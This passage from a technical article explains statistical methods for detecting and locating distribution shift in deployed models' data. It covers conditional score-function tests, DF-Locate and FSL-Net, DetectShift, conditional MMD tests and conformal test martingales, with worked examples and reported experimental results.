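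The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about conditional independence. Suppose we pool the two samples and label each observation Z = 0 if it comes from the reference data and Z = 1 if it comes from the deployment data. Then p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) is the distribution of xⱼ given x₋ⱼ and Z = 0, and q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) is its distribution given x₋ⱼ and Z = 1. The two are equal exactly when xⱼ and Z are conditionally independent given x₋ⱼ, meaning that Z provides no further information about xⱼ once x₋ⱼ is known. Methods for testing conditional independence can therefore also compare conditional distributions, as Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026) point out in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*.

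The test statistic for feature j is a distance between the two conditional distributions, averaged over values of x₋ⱼ. This distance is hard to estimate because the same combination of other features almost never occurs twice. One solution is to take the nearest neighbours of a given x₋ⱼ, which are the reference and deployment points whose other features are most similar to it, and compare the two groups' values of feature j with a KS statistic. With many features, however, even the nearest neighbours may be far away.

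The alternative is to fit a density model to each sample and derive the conditional distributions from the model. This is easy for a multivariate normal distribution. For a neural network, it requires evaluating the density at a grid of values for each feature in turn while holding the others fixed.

### One gradient for every feature

Kulinski and colleagues avoid the grid by using the score function, ∇ log p(x), which is the gradient of the log density with respect to the input. Its component j is the slope of the log density when feature j changes and the other features stay fixed. Since p(x) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) p(x₋ⱼ),

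∂/∂xⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = ∂/∂xⱼ log p(x) − ∂/∂xⱼ log p(x₋ⱼ) = ∂/∂xⱼ log p(x).

The derivative of log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) with respect to xⱼ is the j-th component of the gradient of log p(x), because log p(x₋ⱼ) does not depend on xⱼ. A neural network can compute the whole gradient, and so the derivatives for all features, in one forward and one backward pass.

To compare two distributions, the test uses the Fisher divergence, the expected squared difference between their score functions. Kulinski and colleagues add the expectations under both distributions:

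F(p, q) = E_p ‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖² + E_q ‖∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖².

The squared length is a sum over features, so the divergence is too, and the term for feature j is that feature's test statistic. If this statistic is zero, the two conditional log densities have the same slope everywhere. Both densities must integrate to 1, so they are then identical, provided the feature's range has no gaps.

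In practice, the Fisher divergence can be very small despite a large shift if few data points lie between clusters. Suppose a feature's values form two clusters around −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the clusters' shares change from 50:50 to 90:10. The slopes of the log density barely change within each cluster. They differ between the clusters, but hardly any data lie there, so the Fisher divergence is below 0.0001, while the KS distance is 0.4.

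The full procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a density model to each sample.
2. Compute the gradients of both log densities at points from both samples.
3. For each feature, average the squared differences between the gradients.
4. Resample the pooled data many times, refit the models each time and recompute the statistics. This gives a threshold for each feature.
5. With d features, raise an alarm if any statistic is significant at alpha/d, and name the feature with the largest statistic.

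### The sensor experiments

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors with four patterns of dependence between them. They simulated an attack by replacing one sensor's readings with random draws from that sensor's own distribution. They modeled the density as a multivariate normal distribution, although the simulated readings were far from normal and piled up at both ends of their range.

The difficulty of the task depends on the mutual information between the attacked sensor and the others, which measures how much can be learned about it from them. For normal variables, a mutual information of 0.2 (using natural logarithms) means that the other sensors predict about 33% of the variance in the attacked one, while 0.01 means that they predict only 2%.

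The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct), then recall (the share of attacks found). A result counted as correct only if the test raised an alarm and identified the right sensor.

| Test | Mutual information 0.2 | Mutual information 0.1 | Mutual information 0.05 | Mutual information 0.01 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, normal model | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.044 |
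| KS, normal model | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 1.408 |
| KS, nearest neighbours | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 2.246 |
| KS on each sensor alone | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.200 |

The score-function test was about 30 times faster than the KS test with the same density model, and it detected more attacks. KS tests on single sensors detected almost none, as expected. When the other sensors carried almost no information about the attacked one, the nearest-neighbour test had the highest recall, but more than half of its alarms were false.

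Part of the difficulty comes from searching all 25 sensors. When the user specified in advance which sensor to check, the score-function test's recall at a mutual information of 0.05 rose from 0.55 to 0.88.

Simultaneous attacks on three sensors were easier to detect than to locate. At a mutual information of 0.01, the score-function test detected 71% to 78% of these attacks, depending on the pattern of dependence, but its recall for the individual sensors was only 0.44 to 0.54. The user also had to specify how many sensors the test should flag. Locating an attack also took more data. In simulated streams with a grid pattern, windows of 200 observations were enough to detect 93% of attacks, but recall for the attacked sensors was 0.53 and reached 0.80 only with windows of 600.

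On real time series, the test with a normal model raised an alarm every time without block resampling and almost never with it. Attacks were also hard to locate, and even the more flexible density model correctly located only 4% of those on the household energy data. The main obstacle seems to have been natural change over time. When Kulinski and colleagues shuffled the time order and kept block resampling, the normal model detected and correctly located 96% of attacks on the energy data, 75% on the gas sensor data and 45% on the COVID-19 deaths data.

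### Untouched features can fail the test

A conditional test can also flag features that nobody has altered. For example, three normal variables, x₁, x₂ and x₃, have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.6. In the deployment data, x₁ is replaced by independent draws from its own distribution, and the relation between x₂ and x₃ stays the same. The table shows how each variable depends on the other two.

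| Variable | Reference mean and variance, given the others | Deployment mean and variance, given the others | Fisher statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.375x₂ + 0.375x₃; 0.55 | 0; 1 | 2.98 |
| x₂ | 0.375x₁ + 0.375x₃; 0.55 | 0.6x₃; 0.64 | 0.93 |
| x₃ | 0.375x₁ + 0.375x₂; 0.55 | 0.6x₂; 0.64 | 0.93 |

For a normal variable, the slope of the conditional log density is −(xⱼ − mean)/variance. For x₁, the difference between the reference slope and the deployment slope is −0.818x₁ + 0.682x₂ + 0.682x₃. The expected square of this difference is 0.82 under the reference distribution and 2.16 under the deployment distribution, for a total of 2.98.

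The statistics for x₂ and x₃ are nonzero because x₁ used to help predict them and no longer does. Their conditional distributions have changed, so with enough data the test will reject the null hypothesis for all three variables. The tester therefore has to rely on the ranking, in which the statistic for x₁ is three times the next largest.

How well the ranking works depends on the other variables. With two correlated variables, both statistics are equal, and no test can identify which variable was replaced. The same happens in a large table if two features are related only to each other. But with 25 variables where each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the replaced variable has a statistic of about 6.7 and the others about 0.02, because each intact variable can still be predicted from 23 other intact ones.

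### Why conditional tests need assumptions

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence works for all continuous data. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below alpha for every distribution where the null hypothesis is true, its power is at most alpha for every distribution where the hypothesis is false, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

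The same reasoning applies to comparisons of two samples. Suppose a sensor fails and its readings no longer match those of the others. In both the new data and the reference data, we could change another sensor's readings beyond the tenth decimal place to encode the first sensor's value. The other sensors would then determine this value exactly, by the same rule in both samples, so the null hypothesis would be true. But the data would be practically the same as before, so a test that detects the original failure would raise a false alarm on the altered data.

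Real sensors do not behave like this. A tester can rule such cases out by assuming, for example, that this sensor's readings have similar distributions whenever the other sensors give similar readings. Every practical test relies on some assumption of this kind, and its results are only as reliable as that assumption.

The score-function test's crucial assumption is its density model. A normal model describes only means, variances and linear relations. Suppose one sensor's reading is roughly the square of a second sensor's, and the second sensor's readings are symmetric around zero. The two readings then have zero correlation, so a normal model fits equally well before and after an attacker breaks the relation, and the test has almost no power to detect the change. More flexible models can represent such relations but need more data.

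A poor model can also cause false alarms. Suppose blood pressure rises faster with age among older patients. If the hospital starts admitting older patients, a straight line fitted to the new data will be steeper, even though the relation has not changed. The test may then flag blood pressure as well as age. Resampling the pooled data does not prevent this, because it sets the threshold on the assumption that no feature has changed.

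### Removing features until the samples match

Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, proposed a different approach. Their method, DF-Locate, looks for the smallest set of features whose removal makes the two samples indistinguishable. It works as follows:

1. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell reference data from deployment data.
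2. Estimate the distance between the samples from the classifier's accuracy on held-out data. The distance is 0 if the accuracy is 50% and 1 if it is 100%.
3. Rank the features by how much they helped the classifier, and remove those at the top. The larger the distance, the more features the method removes at once.
4. Repeat with the remaining features until the distance is at most 0.02, half of the features are gone or no feature qualifies for removal.
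5. Look back at how the distance fell as features were removed, and choose the point at which removing more stopped helping.

The method avoids flagging features that have not changed. In the example with three variables, x₂ and x₃ appear to have changed only because of their relation to x₁. Once the method removes x₁, it stops, because x₂ and x₃ have the same joint distribution in both samples.

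DF-Locate assumes that the joint distribution of most features has not changed. This assumption fails for the older patients, because blood pressure and kidney function have shifted along with age. Removing age alone does not make the samples match, so the method would have to remove everything that depends on age. A conditional test with a good density model would identify only age as changed. DF-Locate is therefore better suited to faulty sensors and data-processing errors than to changes in the population.

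The benchmark used datasets with 8 to 198,473 features, and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in ten ways, such as adding noise, shuffling values or replacing them with predictions. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. DF-Locate scored higher on average than the tests of Kulinski and colleagues, even when those tests were given the true number of altered features. Feature-selection methods that examine one feature at a time failed completely when values had been shuffled. However, DF-Locate gives no p-value, and its stopping rule does not guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

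It is also slow, because it trains new random forests in every round. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated training with one neural network, FSL-Net, trained in advance on 1,350 datasets with simulated shifts. The network summarises each sample with simple statistics for every feature, such as its mean and histogram, and with learned summaries that also capture relations between features. It then compares the two sets of summaries and outputs the probability that each feature has shifted. It can be applied to a new pair of samples without further training.

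FSL-Net was about as accurate as DF-Locate on the same benchmark and about 36 times faster on average. On a dataset of 1,227 medical and other traits, DF-Locate took up to 13 hours and FSL-Net took two minutes. With three days of training, the full network had an average F1 score of 0.889, compared with 0.710 for a version that used only the simple statistics, without the learned summaries.

DF-Locate was better than FSL-Net at finding small amounts of added noise and numerical values replaced with predictions from similar records. FSL-Net was better when the replaced values were categories. Several of the alterations used to train FSL-Net closely resemble those in the benchmark, including shuffled values and nearest-neighbour predictions, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of fault. Neither method controls the false alarm rate.

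### Separating changes in inputs and labels

DetectShift, the framework of Maia Polo and colleagues for labelled deployment data, measures every kind of shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q log(q/p),

which is the average, over the deployment distribution, of the log ratio between the two densities. It is zero only if the distributions are the same.

Because q(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x), and likewise for p, the log ratio for an input and its label splits into a part for the input and a part for the label given the input. It can also be split the other way round, so

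total shift = shift in inputs + shift in labels given inputs
= shift in labels + shift in inputs given labels.

For example, suppose the only input is a test that is positive for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 20%. The total shift of 0.0444 can be split into a shift in labels of 0.0444 and no shift in inputs given labels, or into a shift in inputs of 0.0158 and a shift in labels given inputs of 0.0286. Both descriptions are correct, since a positive test now means a higher probability of pneumonia, but the zero in the first identifies the change as a label shift.

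DetectShift estimates the divergences with domain classifiers. For the total shift, a classifier receives the input and the label and estimates the probability that they come from the deployment sample. The estimated density ratio is

q(x, y)/p(x, y) ≈ (n₁/n₂) × P(deployment | x, y) / P(reference | x, y),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reference and deployment observations in the training data. The average log ratio over held-out deployment data is the estimate of the total shift. Classifiers that receive only the inputs or only the labels give the estimates for those, and subtraction gives the two conditional shifts.

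Each null hypothesis needs its own way of simulating data without the shift in question:

| Null hypothesis | How the test simulates it | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same joint distribution, same inputs or same labels | Shuffle observations between the samples | At most alpha |
| Same inputs given labels | Shuffle observations between the samples within each class (local permutation) | At most alpha if the labels are categories |
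| Same labels given inputs | Replace deployment labels with random draws from a model of p(y \| x) (conditional randomisation) | At most alpha plus an error term for the model |

The guarantees differ for the reason Shah and Peters identified. A test of inputs given labels can shuffle patients within a class, because many patients share each label. Two patients rarely have exactly the same inputs, so a test of labels given inputs has to rely on a model.

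The error term can be large because small errors accumulate across labels. Suppose the true probability of a disease is 10% for every patient, and the model estimates 12%. The error term is 0.02 for a single label but about 0.69 for 1,000 labels, so with 1,000 labels the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 74% instead of 5%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

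In simulations with 500 test observations per sample, DetectShift had about as much power as specialised tests to detect shifts in the inputs or the labels. It had clearly more power than the alternatives to detect both conditional shifts. Maia Polo and colleagues also applied it to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a person would fall at least 30 days behind on a debt payment in the next three months. The shift in inputs grew steadily over the period. From February 2020, when the three-month window began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the total shift came from the labels and their relation to the inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that longer payment periods and lower interest rates caused this change.

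The type of shift can suggest a remedy. In another experiment, the reference data were MNIST digits, and up to half of the deployment data came from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. DetectShift detected a shift in the inputs but not in the labels given the inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore retrained a classifier on the MNIST data with more weight on the images that resembled the deployment data, and its predictions improved. Failing to detect a shift in the labels given the inputs supports this remedy less strongly when the test has little power, for example because few deployment labels are available.

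### Kernel tests of conditional distributions

*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) notes that an ordinary MMD test on inputs and labels together may reject the null hypothesis only because the inputs have changed. A rejection therefore does not show that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Moskvichev and colleagues describe the conditional MMD, a family of distances that compare how an outcome y depends on an input x in each sample.

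The distances come in levels, which differ in how much weight they give to common inputs. Level 1 is the easiest to interpret. At each value of x, it computes the squared MMD between the two distributions of y, and then averages over x. Level 0 compares the two relations without regard to how common each input is. Level 2 is the MMD between the joint distributions after giving both samples the same distribution of inputs. For any level s, the squared distance is

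Σᵢ σᵢˢ ‖Δφᵢ‖²,

where the φᵢ are different patterns over the inputs, ‖Δφᵢ‖² is the size of the difference between the two relations along pattern i, and σᵢ is larger for patterns that are prominent in the input data. If two patterns have σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, they have equal weight at level 0. At level 2, their weights are 0.25 and 0.0001, so a difference along the weaker pattern almost disappears.

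No level was best in all the simulations. For one kind of change, power was highest at levels 0 and 0.5 and fell at higher levels. For another, level 0 had the least power. Level 0 also lost power fastest as the number of dimensions grew. A tester can use part of the data to choose a level, but in one experiment this had less power than using level 0, probably because less data remained for the test and the choice was sometimes wrong.

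If the inputs have changed, ordinary shuffling would also count that change as evidence that the relation has changed. To avoid this, the test uses the propensity score, the probability that an observation with input x comes from the reference sample. It reassigns observations to the two samples with these probabilities and keeps the sample sizes fixed. If older patients are more common in the deployment sample, they remain more common there after the reassignment. Moskvichev and colleagues proved that this keeps the false alarm rate at or below alpha for any sample size if the propensity score is known. A researcher who samples fixed proportions of each age group can calculate the score. A hospital that compares this year's patients with last year's would have to estimate it, and the proof does not cover estimated scores.

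Moskvichev and colleagues also tried the test on MNIST, with the digit as x and its image as y. The deployment sample contained more low digits than the reference sample. When the images of each digit came from the same distribution in both samples, the false alarm rate stayed near 5%. When the deployment images were brighter, power approached 1 as the samples grew. The main practical obstacle is computation time. The standard estimates invert a matrix with one row per observation, so they take about eight times as long when the data doubles.

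High-dimensional inputs are another problem. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several tests on 800 simulated observations. One outcome rose with the first two coordinates of the input (or the only coordinate, in one dimension), and the other followed the same rule with its sign reversed for 40% of the observations. The two outcomes had the same overall distribution, so only their relation to the input differed. The table gives each test's power in percent.

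| Dimensions of the input | Joint MMD | Conditional MMD, level 0 | Nearest neighbours | Jin and colleagues' new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.4 |
| 10 | 28.4 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 71.0 |
| 200 | 4.6 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 89.6 |
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 21.8 |

The joint MMD test fails because in high dimensions all inputs are about equally far apart, so the kernel gives nearly every pair the same similarity. Jin and colleagues proved that the joint MMD then compares only the outcomes, which in this simulation have the same distribution in both samples.

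The new test trains two neural networks on half of the data, one to generate each kind of outcome from the input. On the other half, it measures whether real outcomes are more similar to generated outcomes of their own kind than to those of the other kind, then swaps the halves and combines the results. If the two relations are the same, real outcomes are on average equally similar to both kinds of generated outcome, even if the networks are poor. Poor networks therefore reduce the test's power but do not bias it towards false alarms. The networks could also learn to ignore the 198 or 1,998 irrelevant coordinates. The comparison with the joint and conditional MMD tests is somewhat unequal, because those tests need independent samples and so used only 400 observations of each outcome.

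The new test needs both outcomes for every input, but a hospital does not observe the same patient under last year's and this year's conditions. The hospital can still use the test by training a model on the reference data, generating a label for each deployment input and comparing these labels with the real ones. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2026) presents another kernel test that compares a conditional model with data. With either test, a rejection could mean that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or that the model never described it accurately. Running the same test on held-out reference data can help distinguish these explanations, because an inaccurate model should also fail there.

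## Testing for shift over time with conformal martingales

Repeated batch tests at alpha = 0.05 accumulate false alarms. A conformal test martingale can update the evidence after every patient, for as long as the hospital likes, while keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. It turns each observation into a p-value and bets against these p-values being uniformly distributed.

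### From observations to p-values

The null hypothesis is that the stream is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. For an infinite stream, the two conditions are almost the same, because every infinite exchangeable stream is a mixture of streams of independent draws.

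A nonconformity score measures how unusual an observation is. It can be a model's error on a patient, or the distance from an X-ray's features to those of the nearest X-ray in the training data. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) computes every score against a fixed training set outside the stream, so old scores don't have to be recomputed when a new observation arrives.

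The conformal p-value of observation n is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one:

pₙ = ( #{i ≤ n : sᵢ > sₙ} + τₙ × #{i ≤ n : sᵢ = sₙ} ) / n,

where sᵢ is the score of observation i, # counts observations and τₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The second count always includes the new observation itself. Suppose a patient's score is higher than those of eight out of nine earlier patients. One score is higher and one, the patient's own, is equal, so p = (1 + τ)/10, a random value between 0.1 and 0.2.

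The random number also breaks ties. For example, if a tenth of patients have a sepsis alert, and the score is 1 for them and 0 for the rest, the patients with alerts get p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the rest get p-values between 0.1 and 1.

If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the data distribution and the score. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this theorem as the basis of its method for deciding when to retrain a model. The newest of n scores is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n, and τ spreads the p-value evenly over the interval for that rank, so the p-values are uniform. The earlier p-values depend only on the order of the earlier scores, and the rank of the newest score gives no information about that order, so the p-values are also independent.

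Evidence of shift comes from the whole sequence of conformal p-values. A single p-value provides little evidence because it describes one observation, and one in twenty falls below 0.05 even if nothing has changed.

### Turning p-values into capital

Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and places a bet before each p-value arrives. The bet is a betting function f, which may not be negative and must average 1:

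∫₀¹ f(p) dp = 1.

When the p-value arrives, it multiplies the capital by f(p). After n observations the capital is

Cₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ).

The bettor can choose a new function for each bet, based on the earlier p-values. If the p-values are uniform, the expected multiplier is always 1, so the bettor's expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. A process with this property is a martingale, and no betting strategy can make a profit on average. After a shift, unusual observations tend to become more common, so small p-values become more frequent and betting on them starts to increase the bettor's capital.

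One such bet is f(p) = 0.5/√p. Three unusual observations in a row have the following effect:

| p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 39.5 |

A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 0.71. The capital grows if p is below 0.25 and halves at worst.

Ville's inequality gives the threshold for an alarm. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

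P(Cₙ ≥ 1/alpha for some n) ≤ alpha.

At alpha = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and the capital in the example passes it at the third observation. To see why the inequality holds, suppose many bettors play this game on streams without a shift, and each stops on reaching 20. Because the game is fair, their average capital cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those bettors alone would bring the average above 1.

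The bound is often loose. With the bet 0.5/√p, the exact probability of ever reaching 20 is 2.5%, because the capital usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Other bets rarely allow an exact calculation, but a developer can simulate them. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) explains that the capital has the same distribution for every exchangeable stream, so the simulation can use uniform random numbers in place of the p-values.

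### What the false alarm guarantee requires

The bettor may use only the p-values, not the observations behind them. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) describes the problem that arises when an analyst uses the raw data to decide when to stop and then reads off the capital. The average capital at such moments can exceed 1 even without a shift, so it can overstate the evidence. The bound on the probability of ever reaching the threshold still holds.

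Scores that adapt to the stream can invalidate the guarantee. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) give the example of a score that is 0 for any value seen before and 1 for any new value. If the data are continuous, no value ever repeats, so each new observation looks like the most unusual one so far and the bettor's wealth grows without any shift. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related question about models that keep adapting after release. If such a model also produces the scores, they may not be exchangeable even when the data are.

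An alarm shows only that the stream is not exchangeable. As with batch tests, the 5% bound does not cover alarms caused by a flu season, dependent sensor readings or several X-rays of one patient. Two ways to avoid such alarms are to prepare the stream, for example by keeping one X-ray per patient, and to use weighted martingales that allow for some expected changes.

### Mixtures and jumpers

The bet 0.5/√p is the θ = 0.5 case of the family f(p) = θp^(θ−1), where θ lies between 0 and 1. A small θ is a heavy bet on very small p-values, and a θ near 1 is hardly a bet at all. Nobody knows the best θ in advance. For the three p-values in the example it was 0.26, which would have brought the capital to 88, while θ = 0.9 would have brought it to only 2.3.

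A mixture bet divides the starting capital evenly among all values of θ and bets each share using its own θ. The total is still a martingale because an average of fair games is fair. In the example, the total reaches 34, nearly as much as with θ = 0.5, without requiring a choice of θ.

All these bets lose money if observations become less unusual than before, which pushes the p-values towards 1. This can happen if a hospital stops admitting difficult cases. The Simple Jumper of Vovk and colleagues can bet in both directions. It divides the capital equally among three accounts, with ε = −1, 0 and 1, and then repeats these steps:

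1. Take 1% of the capital in each account and share the proceeds equally among the three.
2. When the p-value arrives, multiply each account by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
3. Add up the accounts to get the new capital.

The account with ε = −1 gains from small p-values, the one with ε = 1 gains from large ones, and the one with ε = 0 does not bet. The redistribution keeps some capital in every account, so the Jumper can change direction if the p-values shift from small to large or from large to small. Its bets are cautious, since no observation can multiply its capital by more than 1.5. The three p-values in the example bring the capital to only 1.4.

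### How much the score matters

Vovk and colleagues tested the Simple Jumper on the Wine Quality dataset, which contains chemical measurements and quality ratings for white and red wines. They trained a model on 1,000 white wines to predict the rating, then fed the martingale another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They raised an alarm when the capital passed 100, which limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%. The table shows how many red wines the martingale processed before the alarm, over 1,000 repetitions.

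| Score | Median delay | Middle half of delays |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 26–32 |
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 44–72 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 56–87 |
| Absolute error, neural network | 88 | 62–143 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 131–538 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 300–never |

The signed error, which is the true rating minus the predicted one, worked much better than its absolute value, probably because the models' errors on red wine tended to have the same sign, which the absolute value removes. The distance score was fastest and needs no ratings, so a hospital could use a score like it before labels arrive. But it responds to any change in the inputs, including those the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues argue that a score based on errors is more useful for deciding when to retrain, because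 a model that still predicts well under a covariate shift does not need retraining.

### Betting on more than the mean

The Simple Jumper can profit only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5. Suppose the score is the signed error, and a model starts to make larger errors in both directions. The p-values then pile up near 0 and near 1, but their average stays at 0.5. A bet on small p-values gains when a p-value is near 0, but it loses when one is near 1.

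Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, extends the Jumper with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing complexity. The bets have the form 1 + εLₖ(p), where ε ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the first two curves are

L₁(p) = 2p − 1 and L₂(p) = 6p² − 6p + 1.

The first curve gives the Simple Jumper's bets on the mean. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it gives bets on the variance. For example, with L₁ and ε = −0.5, p-values of 0.02 and 0.98 multiply the capital by 1.48 and 0.52, a net loss of 23%. With L₂ and ε = 0.5, each multiplies it by 1.44, roughly doubling the capital in two steps. The third and fourth curves give bets on skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).

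Combining the curves is harder than using one. With five values of ε per curve, four curves have 625 combinations. Each receives only 1/625 of the money that the Jumper redistributes, so the capital reaches the right combination slowly after a shift. Szabadváry runs a separate Jumper for each curve and multiplies their current average bets. With three curves, this requires 15 accounts instead of 125.

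On the wine data, the extra curves added much more evidence but detected the shift only slightly sooner. When red wines came first and white wines second, the final capital rose from about 10³⁹ with the mean alone to 10⁵⁰ with the mean and variance. In a separate experiment with white wines followed by red ones, the median delay fell from 86 wines to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of one million. The extra curves also lost more capital when there was no shift. On shuffled wines, the final capital was about 10⁻⁸ with the mean alone and 10⁻¹⁵ with both.

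A composite version limits this loss by averaging five jumpers that redistribute between 0.01% and 100% of their capital at each step. The jumper that redistributes everything always holds equal amounts in opposite bets, which cancel out. Its fifth of the starting capital therefore never changes, so the total never falls below 0.2. In the wine experiments, the composite also produced more evidence of real shifts than a jumper with a fixed rate of 1%, but one dataset is weak support for recommending it generally.

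### Separating label shift from changes within classes

An ordinary conformal martingale does not show what kind of shift has occurred. If deployment labels are available, the method in *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates label shift from a change in p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class. Vovk calls the latter concept shift, a term that more often refers to a change in p(y | x).

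The method compares each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label:

pₙ = ( #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, sᵢ > sₙ} + τₙ × #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, sᵢ = sₙ} ) / #{i : yᵢ = yₙ}.

In the pneumonia example, an infected lung in January is compared only with earlier infected lungs. These label-conditional p-values stay uniform when the number of infections rises, as long as infected lungs look the same as before. If a new scanner changes their appearance, the p-values can become uneven and the martingale's capital can grow. The same martingale could also detect a change in which all cats are relabeled as dogs.

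The labels do not have to be exchangeable. Vovk gives the example of handwritten letters in an English text, where "u" almost always follows "q". The sequence of letters is far from random, but the instances of "a" may still be exchangeable.

A second martingale tests for label shift, using scores that depend only on the label. If the whole stream is exchangeable and the two martingales use separate random numbers to break ties, their p-values are independent, so the product of their capitals is also a martingale. For example, a capital of 50 from the labels and 4 from the comparison within classes multiply to give 200, and the hospital can see that most of the evidence comes from the labels.

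Vovk applied this method to the 9,298 USPS digits in their original order. An ordinary martingale reached a capital of more than 10¹⁸. The label martingale ended even higher, so a change in the mix of digits is enough to explain the ordinary martingale's evidence. But the label-conditional martingale also reached about 10¹⁰, so the digits' appearance had changed too. Most of its growth came in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. Vovk reports that other choices of score often gave different results.

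For the first patient with a new disease, there are no earlier patients with the same disease to compare with, so p = τ, which is purely random. The comparison within classes therefore cannot detect the arrival of a new class, and the label martingale has to do so.

### Evidence fades as shifted data accumulate

The test compares each new observation with all earlier ones, including those that came after the shift. Suppose 100 normal observations come before a shift so large that every new score exceeds every old one. The first shifted observation gets a p-value below 0.01. The hundredth is compared with 99 other shifted observations as well as the normal ones, so its p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The 900th can get a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.9, so its distribution is close to uniform. With the bet 0.5/√p, the capital tends to grow for about the first 212 shifted observations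 and to shrink after that.

In one of the wine experiments by Vovk and colleagues, the capital stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines. A user should therefore act when the capital first crosses the threshold. A low value later does not mean that the stream has returned to normal.

Comparing every new observation with the reference sample alone would stop the fading, but the theorem would no longer apply. A finite reference sample never exactly matches the distribution it came from, so the p-values would be slightly uneven in the same way for as long as the monitor ran. A bettor who learned this pattern could eventually pass any threshold without a shift.

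Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that no method can completely remove this limit if it keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level for all distributions. If the number of normal observations is fixed and the new distribution produces only values that the old one could also produce, such a method has some chance of never detecting the shift, however long it runs. Further monitoring adds data only from the new distribution, so the only remedy is a longer record of normal data.

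A long normal period delays detection, because the bettor loses money during it and has to win it back after the shift. With the bet 0.5/√p, the typical loss is about 18% per observation, and after 100 normal observations the capital is typically around four billionths of its starting value. (The average stays at 1 only because a few lucky bettors win enormous amounts.) Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse an example in which the bet matches the new distribution perfectly, yet the delay is still at least about 9% of the time before the change, or about 900 observations after 10,000 normal ones. Procedures that restart the betting address this problem.

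### A shift that was there from the beginning

If a hospital installs a model and starts monitoring it on the same day, the deployment data may already differ from the training data. A conformal martingale that sees only the deployment data cannot detect this difference. All the observations come from the same new distribution, so the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are uniform and the false alarm bound applies to any alarm. Volkhonskiy and colleagues state this limit.

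Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed in simulations with two classes that a conformal martingale can miss a harmful shift. They used the best possible classifier for data in which 25% of cases belong to class 1, then raised that share to 75%, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The score measured how much probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, and the bet was the mixture over θ. When the shift was present from the first observation, the capital did not grow in 50 runs. When 100 unshifted observations came first, a minority of runs detected the shift.

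Gradual changes were also difficult to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of class 1 by five percentage points after every 75 observations. They did this once from 10% to 45%, which barely affects the classifier, and once from 50% to 85%, which seriously degrades it. The capital behaved similarly in both cases and often failed to reach the threshold. The martingales detected a change consistently only when the share rose from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer to track the model's error rate directly.

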